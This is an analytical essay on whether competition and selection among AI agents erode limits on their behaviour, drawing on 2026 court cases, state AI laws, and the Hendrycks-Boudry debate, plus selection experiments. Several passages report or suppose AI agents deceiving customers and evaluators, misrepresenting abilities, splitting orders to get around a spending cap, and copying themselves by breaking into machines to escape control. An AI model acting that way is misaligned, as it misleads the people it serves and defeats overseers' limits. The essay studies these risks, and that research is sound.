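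### The Pentagon and Character.AI

Two events in 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. In the first, an AI company lost a customer over limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25.

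*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. So a customer may object to a developer's power to impose limits as well as to the limits themselves. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

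The dispute shows that a developer can lose a major customer by insisting on limits, but not that the limits lowered Anthropic's total profit. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's during the same year. Without the dispute, it might have grown faster, or more slowly if the company's position attracted other customers. A government also has political reasons for its decisions, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary buyers behave. And the limits restricted what people could use the models for, rather than putting a ceiling on an agent's goal.

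The second event involved harm to users. Character.AI ran AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend. Futurism (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company announced bankruptcy on October 12 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

One would expect this sequence if liability punishes deployers for unsafe products, but it doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. The company could have failed because of competition or the cost of running its models. Finding out would require comparing its legal costs with its other losses, or comparing the company with similar services that nobody sued. The lawsuits also don't show that tighter limits on the chatbots would have been profitable, because they might have driven away users.

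The service may survive. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running, but that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. So bankruptcy can destroy most of a company's value without removing its product from the market. Whether the service's practices change depends on what the new owner has learned from the lawsuits.

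### Fines, audits and insurance

New laws could change which policy is more profitable. From January 1, 2027, New York will require large AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days.

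A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's revenue, so the fine alone would rarely make a costly limit worthwhile. In the example above, adding $1 million to the cost of an accident makes the limit worth only another $20,000 a year. Publicity may matter more. If a public report raised the business lost after an accident from $5 million to $25 million, the accident would cost $55 million in total, and the limit would save slightly more than it costs.

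These laws apply to developers, so they affect most deployers only through the models and terms that developers offer. A deployer's incentives depend more on ordinary liability and insurance.

Audits can make limits on agents profitable even without fines. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Similar audits of deployers would help insurers distinguish safe agents from risky ones.

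Suppose deployers must insure against the full $100 million harm. On average, accidents cost the insurer $3 million a year for a deployer without the limit and $1 million for a deployer with it. If insurers can't tell the two apart and half the deployers use the limit, every deployer pays a premium of $2 million. Those with the limit also bear the limit's own $1 million cost, so each is better off dropping it. Once all of them drop it, the premium rises to $3 million.

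Suppose a deployer pays $200,000 for an audit that proves it uses the limit. Its premium falls to $1 million, and its total cost, including the limit and the audit, is $2.2 million. A deployer without the limit pays $3 million, so the audit makes the bounded agent $800,000 a year cheaper, provided that the auditor checks what the agent and its supervisors do and not only the written policy.

A law could also require every deployer to adopt the same limit. If the limit cost every firm the same fraction of its capital, competition within the market couldn't remove it, though rivals outside the law's reach would still have an advantage. Some limits might not improve safety, however. If a law required people to approve every action, reviewers could comply by approving everything unread. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the question, warns that such a requirement would slow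 work down without necessarily making it safer.

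## Arguments and experiments on selection among AI agents

Selection can act directly on AI agents within a single company, without any firm failing, because people copy the agents that work well and delete the rest. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about what kind of agent this process produces, and a few groups have begun to run experiments.

### Hendrycks's argument

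In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries weakens the safety measures that would otherwise let people decide what AI is like. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.

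To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies want different agents for different jobs, so agents vary. Developers build new agents by adapting or imitating old ones, so each generation resembles the last. People also copy some agents more than others. He adds that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and that an AI generation might eventually take minutes.

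He calls behavior "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does gaining resources, being hard to switch off or merely appearing useful. For instance, managers will be reluctant to remove an agent that is tightly integrated into their firm's daily work.

None of these traits requires an unbounded goal. A hospital may find it very hard to remove a satisficing agent that runs its appointments, while a trading firm can switch off a maximizing one in seconds. Fitness here also means the number of copies, which can differ from profit, since an agent offered at no charge may spread everywhere and earn its developer nothing.

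Hendrycks comes closest to the question of bounded agents when he discusses side-constraints, such as a rule never to break the law. He expects an agent whose only rule is not to get caught to generally do better than one that never breaks the law, because it has all the same options and some extra ones.

Extra options help an agent only if it judges them well. Suppose that ten times a year an agent could earn an extra $5,000 by breaking the law, and that getting caught costs $200,000. Breaking the law pays if the chance of getting caught is below 2.5 percent. If the agent believes the chance is 1 percent when it is really 5 percent, it breaks the law every time and ends up $50,000 a year worse off, on average, than a stricter agent that never does.

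He also expects firms to drop human checks once an agent has gone months or years without needing correction. But a clean record is weak evidence when mistakes are rare, as in the earlier example of the three-week test.

His historical evidence is the move from programs such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to deep learning. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they mostly can't explain what a deep learning system does. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but keeping it would have meant forgoing most of what the newer methods can do. The move is therefore poor evidence about a limit that costs a deployer 2 percent of its profit.

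### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks's reasoning was far too informal for such an extreme conclusion. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had not built one.

Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. Few people want ruthless employees or research assistants, so few may want ruthless AI agents. He also wanted it to assume that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as they do with other people. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get the best possible result from AIs that don't mind risk.

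The second assumption is hard to apply to AI agents. If a worker doesn't mind risk, an employer can charge them a fixed fee and let them keep all the profit from the job. The worker then pays for every mistake, so they have the right incentive to avoid them. An AI agent normally has no money of its own to lose, so its deployer still bears the losses. The first assumption is more promising, and two philosophers made a similar point central to their reply to Hendrycks.

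### Domesticated agents

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and breeders choose which ones reproduce. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Selection produces selfish animals in the wild, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce.

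Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI domesticated by that test, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection, using Lewontin's broad definition to show that it applies to AI and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

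They also list ways in which AI development differs from the standard biological case. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and they borrow improvements across product lines, as if a dog could acquire a useful gene from a cat. For bounded agents, this borrowing means that deployers can keep or drop a limit separately from the model it came with. For example, a deployer can take a rival's better model and add its own approval rule.

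Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army that selects them for lethality has complete control over their reproduction, much as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require agents to become more selfish in small steps over many generations, without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

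This reply shifts the question from the agents' traits to their owners' goals. A deployer mostly wants profit, so it will keep bounded agents if they are profitable and probably drop them if they aren't. Some deployers may prefer cautious agents for their own sake, but the market can select among deployers too. If caution lowers such a deployer's annual growth rate by 4 percentage points, it will fall to a tenth of its rival's size in about 58 years, even if its agents are perfectly domesticated.

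### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which programs copy themselves in an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses examples given by Müller and colleagues. In Tierra, a simulated world, digital organisms competed for memory and processing time without human selection, and parasites evolved. A newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the code of AI agents and keeps the promising versions. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees because the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on programming benchmarks that people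 chose.

The three researchers also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect whether people stay in control. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence that people can control agents that spend money and write code.

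A second disagreement is about who does the breeding. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if the developer selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and the market may reward a quick release over a safe one. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one type will take over. The point about tastes seems right across markets, since a hospital and a trading firm want different things from an agent. But within one market most deployers want profit, so their agents may well converge.

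Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control copying selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Limits inside a firm could have a similar effect. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend at most $500 per order, and its manager tries several prompts each month and keeps the one that gets the most done. If one prompt makes the agent split a $1,500 purchase into three orders, the manager will probably keep it. Each order still obeys the limit, and neither the manager nor the agent needs to have planned a way around it.

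Boudry's comment appeared in *PNAS* in July. It agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but called the authors' view of how close it was "overstated". In Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, the authors gave three main answers:

- Testers can judge complex AI only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures even when people control the breeding.
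- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so by breaking into vulnerable machines. The authors grant that evolution did not cause this, but say that it makes an ecosystem possible.
- When the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should not wait for certainty.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that excessive precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He also noted that dog breeders judged animals by visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That worked because breeders could see a dog's temperament nearly every day, but testing may never reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

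His other main point was that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is doubtful for agents in business. If a manager keeps whichever sales prompt brings in the most orders, a prompt that leads the agent to mislead customers may be copied because customers believe the agent. This could continue until the manager noticed and stopped it.

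In a later letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) try to make the distinction between breeder and ecosystem measurable. They propose checking each system for five properties: the ability to copy itself, features that persist from copy to copy, ways for those features to vary, pressures that select among them, and access to the outside world. They count market performance among the pressures. If a firm rewrites its agents' prompts and keeps the profitable ones, its system would have every property except the first. Their proposed safeguards include records of each agent's ancestry, which would also help economists see which limits firms had dropped and when.

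### A theory of AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers a formal model of the kind Cowen wanted, though for a more distant future. Each AI program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give them. Designs never recur, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree.

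In this model, fitness doesn't necessarily rise. If every program can design only one successor and each is worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean growth factor of a program's descendants over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line is larger after one generation, with 3 units to B's 2, but after five generations B's line has 32 units and A's still has 3.

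Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed, positive chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locked copies keep the population from losing a good design just because its successors turned out worse.

Under those conditions, a limit on an agent's goal eventually disappears if it keeps fitness below the maximum by a fixed amount. But people set the fitness, so if they give computing power only to programs that respect a limit, those programs take over, provided that some program can design such a program. The theorem is therefore compatible with both Hendrycks's fears and Boudry and Friederich's reply. It doesn't include competition between the people who allocate the computing power, through which market selection would act.

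Harris also considers evaluators who can be fooled. Suppose genuine ability can contribute at most 10 units to a program's fitness and deceiving evaluators at most 2. If these contributions add together and evolve independently, average fitness converges to 12, so the population becomes as able and as deceptive as possible. This result wouldn't follow if evaluators cut off programs they caught deceiving them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs could still exploit errors in the tests.

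In a related model, Lo and Zhao (2026, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*) compare evolution by natural selection alone with two faster kinds. In one, agents pass on what they learn. In the other, they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If they judge those variants by the wrong standard, testing more variants only leads them to the wrong behavior sooner.

In the model, a wrong standard slows a group's growth by the same penalty that applies to errors in the survival index. Selection on actual results can still correct the mistake, but slowly. If the standard is as far off as Ben's belief was in the earlier example, a group that behaves correctly needs about 114 generations to gain a tenfold advantage. That could take a few months or a century, depending on how often people replace their agents.

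### A buyer who sees cost but not quality

Boudry and Friederich expect domesticated AI to evolve toward what people want. In the next example, the buyer knows exactly what it wants but can't tell whether it is getting it.

Suppose a company buys answers to tax questions, and each wrong answer eventually costs it $20. A careful agent charges $3 per answer and is right 95 percent of the time, while a quick agent charges $1 and is right 60 percent of the time. Including mistakes, the careful agent costs an average of $4 per question and the quick one costs $9. A company that could see accuracy would choose the careful agent, but if most buyers see only the price, they will choose the quick agent and it will become more common.

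People control the copying at every step in this example, so the agents are domesticated, yet they evolve away from what the buyers want. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". The example also fits Hendrycks's point that appearing useful can be enough for an agent to spread. An agent can spread this way without being selfish or even knowing that it is competing.

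The company can easily fix this market by paying an expert to check ten answers from each agent. The quick agent would then have less than a 5 percent chance of getting nine or more right. Boudry and Friederich's prediction is therefore reasonable where failures are common enough for buyers to notice, but Müller and colleagues have the stronger case where failures are rare.

Many limits on agents fall into the second group. Every month a deployer sees the wages of the people who approve payments, but it may wait years for an accident that they would have prevented. Other limits lower visible costs. A satisficer uses less computing power than an agent that keeps looking for a better option, so a buyer who sees only cost would prefer the satisficer. Whether hidden quality helps or hurts a bounded agent therefore depends on whether the limit lowers or raises visible costs.

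### An experiment with prompts

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated markets. The first charges for computing but not for wrong answers, and the second fines wrong answers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

1. Each run began with 20 agents, whose prompts were altered copies of a two-sentence instruction to answer arithmetic questions. Each agent had 1,000 units of currency.
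2. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent earned 100 units for submitting any answer.
3. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. In the other, agents paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.
4. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

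The agents never learned the rules of the market or their own results, and they kept no memory from round to round, so they couldn't adjust their behavior to the payments. This makes the experiment a clear example of Alchian's point that selection doesn't require intent.

The researchers also ran a control with no payments. In each round, two agents chosen at random left, and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

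| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent broke even at 80 percent accuracy. At the starting accuracy of 37 percent, the average agent lost 215 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in five rounds. By the end, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round. In the market where tokens cost money, an agent had to write no more than 100 tokens to break even. The average agent was still writing more than that at the end and losing 60 units a round, so selection was probably still going on when the experiment stopped.

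### What the control adds

Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent even without selection, probably because Claude tends to make short prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and agents with more elaborate prompts show more of their work. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for the number of tests). Because agents in the same run share ancestors, the researchers treated each run as a single observation, and a test with only ten observations can miss a real effect.

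Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, but it rose about half as much in the control without selection, so selection doesn't account for the whole improvement. Compared with the control, the fines raised final accuracy by 27 points and the token charges lowered it by 57, and both differences were significant. The token charges also clearly shortened answers, but the researchers couldn't show that the fines lengthened them.

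The Price equation, which Harris derives in his paper, separates the two influences. Let z be any trait, such as accuracy, and f an agent's fitness. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f + average change in z from copying

The first term, the effect of selection, depends on the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying. In the control, fitness was unrelated to accuracy, so apart from chance, any change in accuracy came from the second term.

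### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

The same equation explains how a market can change a trait that has no price. Where tokens cost money, an agent's survival depended only on how much it wrote. But agents that wrote less were also less accurate, because the model makes far fewer mistakes in long multiplication when it writes out the steps. The covariance of fitness and accuracy was therefore negative.

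Suppose half the agents are careful, with 90 percent accuracy and a fitness of 0.5, and half are quick, with 10 percent accuracy and a fitness of 1.5. In the next generation, three-quarters of the agents are quick, so average accuracy falls from 50 percent to 30 percent, even though wrong answers did not themselves raise an agent's fitness.

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the control as in the two markets, so it came from the model, not selection. The prompts show how the change happened. They included instructions to double-check calculations where errors brought fines. Where tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others banned any explanation.

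The market that charged for tokens also lost most of its variety. In eight of its ten runs, all surviving agents descended from the same one of the original 20, which never happened in the control. With fines, about five of the original lines survived on average. If a market has already removed most of its careful agents, a later change in the rules may not bring them back until someone writes a careful prompt again.

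Real deployers usually pay for both tokens and mistakes. Suppose a deployer had to choose between the average agents from the end of the two markets. The careful agent writes 283 more tokens per answer, and its accuracy is 84 percentage points higher. At 1 unit per token, it is the better choice if a mistake costs more than about 337 units. With the experiment's fine of 500 units, a buyer would have to catch about two-thirds of the mistakes for the careful agent to do better than the other. Both agents would lose money at those prices, but the careful one would be profitable if tokens cost a tenth as much.

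Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their market is very simple. They used one model and one kind of task, and the agents didn't trade or communicate. They also adjusted some settings in a pilot, including the number of agents and the wording of the instruction to rewrite prompts. The experiment shows that selection can have this effect under some conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

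It also selected among prompts rather than firms or trained models, and none of the agents had a goal with a deliberate ceiling, so its relevance to bounded agents is indirect. In a market where computing is expensive, a limit that makes an agent write less could spread even if no deployer cares about the limit, while one that makes the agent check its work could disappear.

### Deception, audiences and cooperation

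Three other experiments come closer to ordinary competition. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents bid against each other for contracts. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Each agent reflected on its results and rewrote its own instructions, but no agent replaced another, so this was trial and error by individual agents rather than selection from a population. The experiment suggests that an agent with a rule against exaggeration would lose some contracts, at least until customers started checking agents' claims.

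El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on feedback from simulated audiences, so that the models became more likely to produce whatever won approval. In a sales task, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent, while disinformation nearly tripled. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

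This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a limit on behavior, because the instructions had required honesty. It doesn't show how much the dishonesty contributed to sales, since training may also have made the models more persuasive in honest ways. The audiences couldn't check what they read, like the buyer who can't see quality. Training selected among outputs and adjusted the model accordingly, but no firms competed or failed.

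Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that selection can also favor generosity. In their experiment, agents repeatedly decided how much to give to one another. In each of ten generations, the better-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation and earnings rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o.

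The experiment selected strategies written in words, while the underlying models stayed the same. The same rules led to opposite results with different models, which counts against any general claim that selection produces selfish agents. However, the experiment had no control without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model tends to write strategies. A generous agent also isn't necessarily bounded, because an agent that maximizes its long-run earnings may cooperate when others reward cooperation.

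### The missing contest

None of these experiments makes bounded agents compete with maximizing ones. The closest work may be a theoretical paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), which Lo and Zhao describe as studying how selection and learning shape an agent's choice between completing a task and following a rule.

Researchers could adapt the market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment to test directly whether competition eliminates bounded agents. Half the agents would have a limit in their prompts, either a profit at which to stop or a spending cap, and the other half would have the same prompt without it. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement would inherit a profitable agent's limit or lack of one. The experiment would need a control without selection, because a model that rewrites prompts might drop the limit by accident. Researchers would also have to check whether each agent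 still obeyed its limit, since its behavior can change even if the limit remains in its prompt.

The hardest part would be including rare accidents. Each condition in the original experiment involved 5,000 answers, of which maximizing agents would give about half at first. If they caused an accident once in 10,000 tasks, there would be a 78 percent chance of no accidents in 2,500 answers, and the limits would then seem only to reduce earnings. Making accidents a hundred times more common and the loss from each a hundred times smaller would keep the average loss the same. But it would also remove most of the danger that a single accident bankrupts an agent, which is one of the main reasons for having a limit.
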